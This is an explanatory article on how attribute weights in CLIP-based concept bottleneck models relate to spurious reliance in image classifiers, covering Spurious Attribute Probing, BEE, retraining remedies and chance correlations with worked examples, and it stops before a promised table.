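# Spurious and causal attributes in image classifiers: what a high attribute weight shows

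## Attributes, weights and two causal questions

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list of categories. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used to train and compare classifiers since 2009, has a standard list of 1,000 categories. One is "fireboat", a vessel with pumps and water cannons that fights fires on ships and along the shore. Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why a classifier labelled a given photograph a fireboat.

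Attributes can give a readable description of a classifier. They are visual properties or accompanying things that people can put into words, such as hull, red paint or sea. Each attribute has a weight for each category, and a large weight means that the attribute counts heavily in that category's favour. Large weights are harder to interpret when the attribute belongs to the surroundings. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports sea and lake among the attributes with the largest weights for fireboat. Those weights alone don't show that the model recognises water and not boats.

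A core attribute, such as the hull of a fireboat, is part of the object itself. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses a stricter definition, in which core attributes are "always a part of the object definition". It calls all other attributes spurious, which only tend to occur with the object, as fingers do with a band-aid. The word "always" would exclude red paint, since some fireboats are white. Under the looser definition, the paint on a fireboat is core because it is on the boat. Researchers disagree about the word "spurious", so "non-core" is the safer name for an attribute, such as the sea around a fireboat, that accompanies the object without being part of it, whether or not a model uses that attribute.

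### From image to attribute score

Attribute scores usually come from a vision-language model, which places images and texts in one space so that they can be compared. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet and trained CLIP's two networks on them together. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length.

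Training goes in batches of N pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case). A batch allows N × N ways of putting an image with a text, and only N of them are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. For two embeddings u and v, cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify a photograph, a user writes a text for each category, such as "A photo of a fireboat", and picks the category whose text is most similar to the image. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still gives this as the standard rule.

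The same comparison works for any text. If "sea" replaces the category prompt, the similarity becomes an attribute score, a number for how strongly sea shows up in the image. The procedure compares the whole image with the text, without locating the sea.

### From scores to a category

A concept bottleneck model first computes attribute scores and then predicts the category from those scores alone. Older versions needed experts to choose the attributes and label them by hand. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, automated the job. They had the language model GPT-3 write sentences about each category, cut the sentences into short phrases, struck out the category names, and kept phrases that were varied and that matched few categories. CLIP then scored every image against every phrase. In the form that Tian and colleagues adapted from this work, the whole model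 is two lines:

g = x · Eᵀ

prediction = softmax(g · Wᵀ)

Here x is the image embedding. Each row of the matrix E is the embedding of one attribute's text, so g is a list with one score per attribute. W has a row for each category and a column for each attribute, and W_ij is the weight of attribute j for category i. Multiplying g by Wᵀ gives one total per category. Softmax turns these totals into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training leaves CLIP unchanged. It adjusts only W until the correct labels of the training images become probable, and nothing in this process favours attributes that are part of the object.

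A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The model has two categories, fireboat and fire engine, and three attributes. Its input is a photograph of a fireboat at work in a bay.

| Attribute | Score | Weight for fireboat | Weight for fire engine | Added to fireboat | Added to fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hull | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| red paint | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
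| sea | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Softmax turns totals of 2.9 and 0.9 into an 88% probability of fireboat. Now put the same boat in dry dock, so that the sea score falls to 0.1 and the other scores stay put. The fireboat total drops to 1.3 and the probability to 60%. A photograph of empty water, with a sea score of 0.9 and 0.1 for both hull and paint, comes out as a fireboat with 86% probability, almost as high as the real thing. (With only two categories on offer, one of them has to win. In a model with a category for seashores, the empty water would probably go there.)

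Even in this toy model, a weight is hard to interpret on its own, because predictions depend on the gap between one category's weight and another's. Adding 5 to the red-paint weight of both categories makes red paint by far the heaviest attribute for fireboat, at 5.5, but changes no predictions, because each image's two totals rise by the same amount. Predictions also depend on the scores, so a heavy weight does little to tell images apart if the attribute's score hardly varies from image to image.

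Attribute weights also depend on how the classifier is designed. Yang and colleagues apply a softmax to the weights, which makes them all positive, so an attribute can count against a category only by having a higher weight for another category. They also start training with a higher weight wherever GPT-3 proposed the attribute for that category. When there are few training images, part of a high weight may be left over from this starting value.

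### Why an attribute and a category go together

Training fits W to labelled photographs, so a high weight on sea usually comes from a correlation in those photographs, where sea appears more often with fireboats than with other things. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) say a feature is correlated with a category when it often appears with the object but also appears without it. Their example is the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images but can also appear without a hummingbird.

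Parts are the simple case. Hulls go with fireboats because a fireboat has a hull.

Other attributes occur together because they share a common cause, which statisticians call confounding. Ice-cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, by Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, gives the example of microwaves, which tend to appear in photographs with refrigerators, sinks and ovens because all of them are found in kitchens. A fireboat's purpose explains both its water cannons and the water beneath it, and the harbour explains the other vessels in the frame. *SpurLens* (2025) measured how much the recognition of an object differs between images with and without something that accompanies it. For fireboats, tugboats gave the largest gap in four of the five multimodal models tested, between 25 and 46 percentage points.

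A correlation can also come from the way people took and collected the pictures. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Even on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it reached 61%, compared with 20% for guessing, partly because one dataset had many side views and another had many racing cars. They attribute such differences to selection (many datasets come from keyword searches) and capture (photographers tend to shoot a given object in the same few ways).

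Newer collections have the same problem. *SNAP* (2025), a study of camera settings in popular datasets, found that most of the images were taken in well-lit places. According to *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a collection drawn only from the photo site Flickr leans towards personal photographs and landscapes, while one filtered for similarity to ImageNet leans towards pictures of single objects.

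The images a dataset leaves out matter as much as the ones it includes. Torralba and Efros call this negative set bias, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the example of a dataset with too few images of the sea without a boat. If every training image of the sea contains a boat, the sea distinguishes boats from cars and dogs about as well as a hull does. In the COCO-Stuff dataset, Singh and colleagues counted 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 of skis without one.

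An attribute can also get a high weight by chance. Suppose half of all outdoor photographs have an overcast sky. Four photographs of fireboats will then all be overcast one time in sixteen, even if fireboats and clouds have no causal link and the collection is unbiased. A model trained on four such photographs could give clouds a high weight.

Fireboats work on water, photographers like to catch them spraying in open bays, and the training set may contain few pictures of empty sea. A single weight on sea can reflect all of these origins, and we can't tell from the weight alone how much each contributes.

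### Two causal questions

People who worry about such weights often say that a model should use causal attributes. This phrase conflates two questions, whether the attribute makes something a fireboat in the world and whether it changes the model's output.

In the world, sea does not make a boat a fireboat, since a fireboat would still be one if the bay were drained. Whether the model would still answer "fireboat" without the sea is a separate question, which depends on how the model works rather than on facts about boats. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) insist on this separation in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. Outside it, the class may even cause the attribute, as when a vessel has water cannons because somebody built it as a fireboat.

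Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define each question by what a "no" would look like. Attribute j is irrelevant to a model f if some function h gives the same output without it:

f(x) = h(x without x_j), for every x

It is causally irrelevant to the true category Y if setting it to any value a or b leaves the distribution of Y alone:

P(Y | do(X_j = a)) = P(Y | do(X_j = b))

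The "do" means that someone sets the attribute rather than waiting for images that happen to have that value. Raskutti and colleagues treat statistical association as a further, separate question, and show by counterexample that the answers can differ.

Most of the confusion comes from association. A two-variable example from Janzing and colleagues can be applied to boats. Suppose a model outputs 1 if there is a hull and 0 if not, and ignores the sea. Half the photographs have both hull and sea, and the other half have neither. An analyst explains an output of 1 with Shapley values, which average what each attribute adds over every order of revealing them. Before anything is known, the expected output is ½. Revealing the sea first raises it to 1, because a hull always comes with it, so the sea adds ½. Revealing the sea after the hull adds nothing. The sea's Shapley value is therefore ¼, even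 though the model ignores it. If the analyst instead sets the sea to present and leaves hulls at their natural frequency, the expected output stays at ½ and the sea's value is zero.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but the method based on association gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs, while the method based on intervention gave it none. Chen and colleagues consider the first result acceptable in some settings. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what would change the bank's model, but a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response wants to learn about the data and may want credit spread over correlated genes. The mistake is to use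 either method for the other's purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists confusing causal effects with associations as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

Crossing the two questions gives four cases. The water jet is a documented one; the other three are illustrations.

| | Changes the model's output | Does not change the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps make the image a fireboat** | A hull, in a model that loses the category when the hull goes | Water cannons too small in the picture for the model to register |
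| **Does not make the image a fireboat** | A water jet, which leads classifiers to label fountains as fireboats | An overcast sky, common in the training photographs but without effect on the prediction |

The water jet example comes from Neuhaus and colleagues. In ImageNet, jets appear in images of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and classifiers label many fountains with a jet as fireboats. The jet is therefore a case of spurious reliance. We won't know whether the sea is another until someone changes it in the images and checks the classifier's output.

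In a concept bottleneck model, W determines exactly how much the output changes if the sea score rises and the other scores stay fixed. But a photographer cannot change one score at a time. Painting the water out of a picture alters the whole embedding and may also change the scores for hull and red paint, so the sea weight alone doesn't determine how the output will change. W also belongs to a layer trained on top of CLIP, so CLIP doesn't use W when classifying an image by comparing it with "A photo of a fireboat".

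Between a high weight on sea and the conclusion that a model relies spuriously on sea, then, lie these questions:

1. Do sea and fireboats go together in photographs generally, or only by luck in the training images?
2. Does the sea score carry information about the category, or does its weight only help to cancel noise in another score?
3. Does the score named "sea" measure sea, or something that tends to come with it, such as boats?
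4. Does the output of the model in question change when the sea changes and everything else stays fixed?
5. If it does, is that response spurious, or a reasonable use of context?

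## The case for reading a high weight as a warning

Answering those five questions for even one attribute takes new or edited photographs, and a large classifier can have thousands of attributes, so nobody will do it for all of them. The best case for attribute weights is that they come with any fitted concept bottleneck model and may help a researcher choose which attributes to examine first. Tian and colleagues, who reported the heavy weights on sea and lake for fireboat, built a method on this idea and tested it on eleven datasets.

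### A few bad attributes in the pool

CLIP can adapt to a new task from as few as 16 photographs per category, but the adapted model often does poorly on categories that were missing from those photographs. Some methods counter this by adding attributes to each category's text, so that the text for a mountain bike also mentions wheels. CPL picks the attributes from a fixed vocabulary according to their similarity to the training images, while ArGue gets them from a language model. Both methods also pick up attributes of the surroundings. For example, a language model asked what a mountain bike looks like may list trees and a road along with the wheels.

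Tian and colleagues manually reviewed the attributes of both methods on four datasets (aircraft, scenes, flowers and textures). For each category, they looked at five training images with heatmaps, consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT, and judged whether each attribute was part of the main object. They deleted those that were not, which made up fewer than 7% of the total. They trained on half of each dataset's categories (the "base" categories) and tested on both halves. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the deletions.

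| Method | Base categories | New categories | New categories, only images free of the deleted attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 75.79 → 76.18 | 65.30 → 67.66 | 45.86 → 53.54 |
| ArGue | 75.53 → 75.85 | 66.07 → 67.69 | 44.70 → 52.38 |

The deletions did not lower accuracy on the base categories. The gain was largest, at 7.7 points for both methods, on images without the usual surroundings. Telling the language model to describe only the object worked much less well. It cut the share of non-core attributes from 6.06% to 5.76% and raised ArGue's accuracy on new categories by about a quarter of a point.

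This first experiment did not use weights. It is evidence that non-core attributes do harm as a group, at least in methods that include them in the category's text.

### Spurious Attribute Probing

Sorting attributes by hand is too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It also treats all non-core attributes alike, including those that appear in a few photographs by chance. Tian and colleagues replace hand sorting with an automatic method, Spurious Attribute Probing, which has three steps.

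1. **Questions.** GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, looks at training photographs of a category and answers three questions. The first asks for all the visual cues in the photograph, the second whether the listed objects are part of (say) the fireboat, and the third for a detailed description of the fireboat. The first two answers together give the non-core attributes, and the third gives the core ones. About 16 photographs per category are enough, since accuracy hardly improved with 32 or 64.
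2. **Fitting.** A concept bottleneck model learns a weight for every attribute and category, in the way the previous section described.
3. **Threshold.** For category i, the method flags as spurious every non-core attribute j whose weight reaches a threshold γ:

flagged(i) = { j non-core : W_ij ≥ γ }

The third step assumes that training gives high weights to attributes that help separate categories across the whole training set. Sea should get a high weight for fireboats because it appears in many of their photographs and separates them well from other categories, while a ladder that happens to appear in one photograph does little to separate them and should get a low weight. The method flagged fork, plates, dining car and tablecloth for apple pie, and mouse, coffee, charger and worktable for laptop.

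A high threshold misses some attributes that the model relies on, and a low one lets in false positives. The scale of the weights also differs between categories, so Tian and colleagues set the threshold, γ, separately for each category, based on the weights of its core attributes.

### A training remedy built on the flags

A second method, Spurious Attribute Shielding, uses the flagged attributes to change how the model trains. The image generator Stable Diffusion produces 16 pictures of each flagged attribute, and each set forms a "pseudo category". While the model learns its main task, it also learns to tell photographs of the real category from pictures in the pseudo categories. The total loss is the main loss plus λ times the loss on this side task, and a λ of about 2 worked best.

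A model that relies on sea to identify fireboats will do badly at telling fireboats from empty sea, so the side task trains it to use the boat itself. In effect, the generated pictures correct what Torralba and Efros called negative set bias by supplying the empty seas that the training set lacks.

Averaged over eleven datasets and eleven adaptation methods, the remedy raised accuracy on new categories from 74.82% to 77.36%. Tian and colleagues ran several checks on where the gain came from, and the most relevant one varies the threshold:

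| Threshold γ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Set per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new categories (%) | 76.21 | 76.60 | 76.41 | 76.01 | 75.30 | 74.82 | 77.36 |

At a threshold of 1.0, accuracy is the same as without the remedy, which suggests that the method flags hardly any attributes. At a threshold of 0, it flags every non-core attribute unless its weight is negative. The results are best between these two thresholds, as we would expect if the weights help separate harmful attributes from harmless ones.

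With three adaptation methods, accuracy on new categories averaged 72.94%. Adding 16 generated pictures of the category itself raised it to 73.53%, and adding another 16 real photographs per category raised it to 74.34%. Adding generated pictures of the flagged attributes raised it to 76.36%, so more data alone would not explain the improvement.

The weights may also show which categories need the remedy. To save time, Tian and colleagues ranked ImageNet's categories by the average weight of their flagged attributes relative to the average weight of all their attributes, and applied the remedy only to the top tenth. This kept more than four fifths of the gain with both adaptation methods they tried (0.92 of 1.11 points for one, 1.19 of 1.45 for the other). They did not compare this with a random tenth, which might also have kept a good part of the gain because the categories share trained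 parameters.

One experiment used ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the background colour is known to be spurious. Each digit has its own background colour in training, and the colours are shuffled in the test. GPT-4V identified attributes such as a green background, and the remedy raised accuracy by 12 to 13 points with all three adaptation methods. This is about as easy as such a problem gets, because each digit has one planted attribute that never varies in training.

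Perhaps the best argument for reading a high weight as a warning is that the flags were useful outside the model that produced them. The remedy also improved prompt-tuned and adapter-based versions of CLIP, which have no attribute weights. If the sea weight were just a quirk of the bottleneck, training other models not to rely on sea should not have helped them.

### What the accuracy gains leave open

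All of this evidence concerns sets of attributes. Better accuracy doesn't show that each flag was right, because a few correct flags can outweigh many wrong ones. Suppose the method flags gulls for fireboat, although gulls don't affect the model's predictions of that category. The remedy then teaches the model to tell gulls from fireboats, which it could already do, so the wrong flag does little harm. Tian and colleagues warn that false positives impair training, but they don't report an error rate per attribute, even in the appendices. Their comparison with human labelling has the same limit. They removed the attributes chosen by each approach, one category at a time, and found that the automatic choices gave similar or better accuracy. They did not report how often the two approaches agreed, or whether the model responded to the attributes chosen.

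The threshold table also shows that the weights contribute less than they first appear to. Flagging almost every non-core attribute gains 1.39 points over no remedy, and the per-category threshold gains 2.54. More than half of the benefit therefore comes from separating core from non-core attributes, which GPT-4V does without the weights. The best single threshold, 0.2, gains only 0.39 points more than flagging almost every non-core attribute.

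Another experiment used only test photographs that bore little resemblance to the flagged attributes. On ImageNet, the adaptation method PromptSRC scored 72.46% on all test images and 63.06% on this subset. The remedy raised these scores to 73.82% and 68.55%. It helped most where the flagged surroundings were missing, which fits the claim that the model had relied on them. But these photographs are unusual in other ways too. An aircraft with no sky behind it may be in a hangar or so close that only part of it fits in the frame, and either would make it harder to recognise. The drop from 72.46% to 63.06% therefore doesn't measure reliance on the surroundings. The larger gain on the subset is better evidence of reliance, though only for the flagged attributes as a group.

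Tian and colleagues also report that flagged attributes have much higher weights than the average attribute, for example 67% against 37% for apple pie. This difference was almost guaranteed, because the method selects attributes for their high weights.

In the appendices, however, removing the spurious attributes lowered the accuracy of two methods, DCLIP and CuPL, which classify images with attribute descriptions from a language model and involve no training. Averaged over seven datasets, accuracy fell from 66.58% to 65.83% for DCLIP and from 67.69% to 66.79% for CuPL. DCLIP lost about two thirds of its advantage over plain CLIP, which scored 65.42%. Tian and colleagues take this as further proof that the model is biased towards such attributes. It also shows that the attributes carry real information about ordinary photographs. Removing them therefore makes a model worse at simply naming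 what is in a picture, although it helps the model cope with new categories.

### Two readings of the adaptive threshold

The rule for setting the threshold per category matters a good deal, since it produced the best result, but the paper words it in two ways. It sets γ to the lowest weight among the category's core attributes. The same sentence then says that the flagged attributes are those with weights "higher than any of the core attributes", which most readers would take to mean higher than all of them. The two versions can disagree completely, as these invented weights for fireboat show:

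| Attribute | Kind | Weight | Above the lowest core weight (0.04)? | Above every core weight (0.90)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hull | core | 0.90 | | |
| water cannon | core | 0.55 | | |
| porthole | core | 0.04 | | |
| sea | non-core | 0.70 | flagged | not flagged |
| dock | non-core | 0.10 | flagged | not flagged |
| gulls | non-core | 0.05 | flagged | not flagged |

The first version flags all three non-core attributes, and the second flags none. A fixed threshold of 0.4 would flag only the sea, which is probably what most people want.

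The first version is more likely because it matches the formula, but it lets the weakest core attribute set the threshold. Portholes may have a low weight simply because they are too small for CLIP to detect, which has no bearing on whether the model relies on gulls. The more core attributes GPT-4V lists, the more likely it is that one has a weight near zero, and then the rule flags almost everything. A threshold of 0 also flags almost everything, and it scored 1.15 points lower. So either the core attributes seldom had such low weights, or the experiments used something closer to the second version. The published accuracies aren't enough to tell which.

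### What a filter is worth

A filter can be useful even if many of its flags are wrong. Take 100 non-core attributes, and suppose that the model relies on 20 of them. The threshold catches 16 of these 20 and also flags 12 of the other 80. (These counts are invented, because nobody has published real ones for Spurious Attribute Probing.)

| | Model relies on it | Model does not rely on it | Total |
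|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 68 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 28 flagged attributes, the model relies on 16, or 57%. A flag alone is therefore a poor basis for concluding that the model relies on a particular attribute, such as sea. But the flags save a researcher a lot of work in choosing which attributes to test. Testing all 28, by changing each one in the images and watching the output, will find 16 of the 20 attributes the model relies on, whereas testing 28 attributes at random would find five or six.

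The share of correct flags also depends on how many attributes the model relies on. The same filter catches 80% of the attributes that the model relies on and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. If the model relies on only 5 of the 100 attributes, the filter flags about 18, and only 4 of those flags are correct. So the same weight on sea can justify quite different degrees of suspicion in a model trained on 16 photographs per category and in one trained on millions of varied images.

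### Reading the weights of an ordinary classifier

A concept bottleneck model needs its list of attributes before training. Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024), in *WASP*, avoid this requirement with a method that they later renamed BEE. They train a linear layer on CLIP's image embeddings, with one list of weights w_k for each category k. Each list has the same length as a CLIP embedding and starts as the text embedding of the category's name. Training moves the weights away from that embedding and towards whatever helps to classify the training images. A researcher can then compare the trained weights with the embedding of any phrase.

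The phrases come from automatic captions of the training images. BEE drops those that name a category or a broader or narrower term for it, and scores each remaining phrase c for each category k:

score(k, c) = w_k · c − (the smallest w_k′ · c over all categories k′)

The subtraction cancels any amount that all the categories share, such as the extra 5 in the earlier red-paint example. BEE then sorts the scores and sets the cutoff where the curve of sorted scores falls furthest below a straight line from its first point to its last.

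For fire truck, the top phrases were "firefighter spraying" and "group of firefighters". To test their effect, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl, an ImageNet category, on its own and 1,000 with firemen beside it. ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, recognised every peafowl on its own but only 30.1% of those with firemen. A second subject makes any picture harder to classify, so the kind of mistake matters more than the number. In a smaller set of 40 pictures from a different generator, the classifier on top of CLIP misclassified half of the peafowl with firefighters, always as fire trucks. In another test, the presence of "shrimp and pasta", a top phrase for American lobster, cut the recognition rate for Bernese mountain dogs from 99.8% to 10.6%.

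These confirmations are impressive, but they cover only a handful of the 368,170 candidate phrases for ImageNet, and Păduraru and colleagues chose which ones to test. The size of the effect also differed greatly between models. A second published set of weights for the same ResNet-50 design still recognised 80.1% of the peafowl with firemen, and the largest vision transformer recognised 99.7%. So a phrase flagged in one model's weights can be a serious problem for a second model and almost irrelevant to a third.

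Some top phrases on the lists are of a different sort, such as "osprey flying" for bald eagle, "kettle sitting on" for coffeemaker and "crayons" for eraser. Ospreys look like bald eagles but don't accompany them the way firefighters accompany fire trucks. The argument for BEE is about drift, but its score uses only the final weights, without subtracting the starting ones. A phrase that was close to the category's name from the beginning can therefore score high even if training added nothing.

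Păduraru and colleagues compared BEE's phrases with randomly chosen non-core phrases, which Tian and colleagues did not do. One dataset was Waterbirds, in which birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds and most waterbirds appear over water. The researchers removed all the exceptions from the training set, so that background and category matched perfectly, then added a penalty that pushes every category's weights to be equally similar to a flagged phrase. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst, was 43.2% without the penalty, 46.6% with random phrases and 57.9% with BEE's phrases. Most of the gain therefore came from the ranking by weight. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the misleading cue, there was hardly any gain, with corresponding figures of 9.6%, 9.4% and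 10.4%.

Waterbirds without exceptions is also where weights have their clearest advantage over other evidence. Methods that look for patterns in a model's mistakes need pictures the model gets wrong, such as a duck in a forest. If the collection has no such pictures, these methods have no mistakes to study, but researchers can still examine the weights.

### Crossing out attributes and retraining

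If a high weight on lake is a warning, the obvious response is to set that weight to zero. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested the effect of doing this in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. One of their models was a concept bottleneck on top of CLIP, trained with a penalty that leaves only about 10 to 30 attributes in use. Six computer science graduate students reviewed these attributes and removed those that seemed spurious. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

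| | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Attributes crossed out | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Crossed out, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Crossed out, then CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Crossing out attributes made the model worse on the images that the change should have helped. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that such a small model had relied on the background instead of the useful attributes, which left it little basis for classifying images after the change. In a second model, with 100 to 200 image-patch attributes, crossing out improved the result on Waterbirds slightly, from 71.9% to 74.4%.

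Their own method, CBDebug, records how strongly each training image scores on the crossed-out attributes. It then shuffles the category labels, which breaks any link between background and category, and trains a small classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs of scores and labels from real ones. If η is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight η / (1 − η) in retraining. Images that go against the correlation get high weights. For one participant's choices, the 56 waterbirds over land averaged 7.1 and the 1,057 waterbirds over water averaged 0.6. Finally, CBDebug blends pictures of the unwanted attributes into some of the low-weight images, so those attributes are no longer a reliable sign of either category. The results varied a lot between runs (the 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16 points), but the improvement over the original model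 is large.

The students often disagreed about what to cross out. Two of them judged each trained model, and for attributes given as words their average agreement was only 51% on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift, compared with 98% and 82% for image patches. This is a problem for any method that, like Spurious Attribute Probing, begins by sorting attributes into core and non-core by name. Tian and colleagues did their hand-sorting themselves, so their work doesn't measure how far other people would agree with it.

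Ordinary retraining also changed the list of top attributes. At first, the five heaviest attributes for waterbird included beach, harbor and lake. After these were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "water" entered the top five. For landbird, bamboo replaced forest and tree. The model had presumably been using the water all along, but gave "water" little weight because beach, harbor and lake already represented it. A low weight on an attribute therefore does not guarantee that the model ignores it, since a near-synonym on the list may have the weight instead. Some of the 4 missed attributes in the invented count above could be of this kind.

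## Attributes that match a category by chance

A model can use an attribute that has a low weight, and an attribute can also get a high weight by chance. Tian and colleagues count an attribute that accompanies a category "merely by chance" as a false positive. They rely on their threshold to remove it, assuming that a coincidence gets a low weight. The assumption fails for an attribute that appears by chance in 11 of 16 fireboat photographs, because in the training data this coincidence looks the same as a lasting pattern.

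### Sixteen photographs per category

Suppose that a bottleneck model learns to tell fireboats from fire engines from 16 photographs of each, and that half of all photographs of either vehicle have an overcast sky. Let X be the number of overcast fireboat photographs and Y the number of overcast fire engine photographs. Each should be about 8, but the chance that X exceeds Y by at least 6 is

P(X − Y ≥ 6) ≈ 0.025

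This equals the chance of getting at least 22 heads in 32 coin tosses, where each fireboat under cloud and each fire engine under a clear sky counts as a head. Eleven overcast fireboats against five overcast fire engines would look like a pattern to most people, and a model fitted to these photographs would probably give clouds a positive weight for fireboat. Among 500 such irrelevant attributes, about 12 will show a gap at least this large and appear to indicate a fireboat, and about 12 more will appear to indicate a fire engine.

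Real attributes are correlated with each other, so chance matches tend to come in clusters. If most of the fireboats happen to be photographed under cloud, grey water and dim light will probably match the fireboat category too. The average number of chance matches is still 12, but one set of photographs may have three and another 40.

High accuracy on the training photographs does not rule out chance matches, because a linear layer with 500 attribute scores and only 32 photographs can usually reproduce any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. More photographs reduce the risk, and with 160 per category, a gap of the same proportion almost never arises by chance. More categories increase the risk, because each one is another opportunity for a chance match. If ImageNet's 1,000 categories have 16 photographs each, an irrelevant attribute found in half of all photographs will appear by chance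 in at least 14 of the 16 for about two categories.

Tian and colleagues' procedure adds to the risk, because GPT-4V proposes attributes from the same few photographs that the bottleneck learns from. If an attribute happens to be unusually common in those photographs, GPT-4V is more likely to propose it and the bottleneck is more likely to give it a high weight.

### An accident in the explanation or in the model

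What a chance correlation means depends on which network learned from the unlucky photographs.

Suppose a researcher freezes CLIP and trains a bottleneck layer on top of it, using 16 photographs per category. If clouds happen to match a category in those photographs, only the new layer can learn the match. CLIP doesn't use that layer, so a flag that marks clouds as a spurious attribute of CLIP is false.

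If the researcher has also adapted CLIP itself on the same 16 photographs, the adapted model can learn the chance correlation between clouds and fireboats too, and may then miss fireboats under a blue sky. The model would then really rely on clouds, even though the correlation is accidental. The flag would still be a false positive under Tian and colleagues' definition, but a user of the model would want to know about the reliance, and training against pictures of clouds might well help.

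The closest evidence on this second possibility comes from skin-cancer classifiers. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so any link between a clinical feature and the label was accidental. They used an image generator to strengthen one feature at a time, such as pigmentation, and recorded how the classifiers' output changed. The response was significantly positive, by a standard test, in 13% of the combinations of feature and starting images. Classifiers trained on the real labels responded about four times as strongly to pigmentation.

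A network that learned from meaningless labels can therefore respond to a named attribute, but the responses may not come from chance correlations in the labels. Eleven of the 18 classifiers responded most to pigmentation, whereas independent chance correlations would probably have been spread more evenly across the features. The pigmentation changes may have altered the images more than the other changes did.

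### Fresh photographs and shuffled labels

The simplest check is to fit the bottleneck again on new photographs. An irrelevant attribute that reached the gap of 6 once has a 2.5% chance of reaching it again, so usually none of the 500 irrelevant attributes will reach it both times. By contrast, an attribute that really is present in three quarters of fireboat photographs and a quarter of fire engine photographs has an 85% chance of reaching the gap in any new set.

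If an attribute passes the test on both the old and the new photographs, this shows that the correlation holds in photographs from the source they came from. New photographs from the same website as the old ones will be taken in similar ways, so a correlation that photographers create will appear in them too.

Refitting can also miss a model's reliance on a spurious attribute. Suppose CLIP has adapted to 16 photographs of fireboats under cloudy skies. If clouds and fireboats no longer go together in the new photographs, a bottleneck fitted to the correct labels will give clouds no special weight, even though the adapted model may still rely on them. To check for this, the researcher should fit the new bottleneck to the adapted model's own predictions on the new photographs.

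Chance can also affect the attribute scores. Instead of using a text embedding, some methods learn what "striped" looks like by comparing example images with randomly chosen reference images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) warns that the results can shift between runs because the reference images change.

Without new photographs, a researcher can use a permutation test. It keeps the photographs and their attribute scores, shuffles the category labels among them, and refits the model. Any weight that clouds now receive is due to luck. After B shuffles, the p-value is

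p = (1 + number of shuffles with a weight at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Twenty shuffles are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21. A low p-value means that luck in this set of photographs is a poor explanation of the weight. The weight could still come from bias in how the photographs were collected, because shuffling breaks every link between attributes and labels, including those caused by bias.

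*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a further control, a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because they had run a very large number of tests without correcting for it. The 2025 paper reports a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. Several components of its internal activity correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. Effects that are too large for chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to detect. Shuffling the labels won't reveal them, because a random network does pass on some information about its input.

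### The price of testing many attributes

A permutation test can cover all attributes at once if the researcher records the largest weight from each shuffled fit and compares the real weights with these maxima. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used this method on a language model's internal features, comparing their average activity on two sets of texts. The largest real difference was 31.55. The largest difference in each of 200 shuffles was far below that, averaging 1.43.

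Real effects are rarely that clear, and when they aren't, a strict correction discards most of them. Suppose that, besides the 500 irrelevant attributes, there are 50 genuine ones, each present in three quarters of the fireboat photographs and a quarter of the fire engine photographs. The table shows the average results as the required gap increases.

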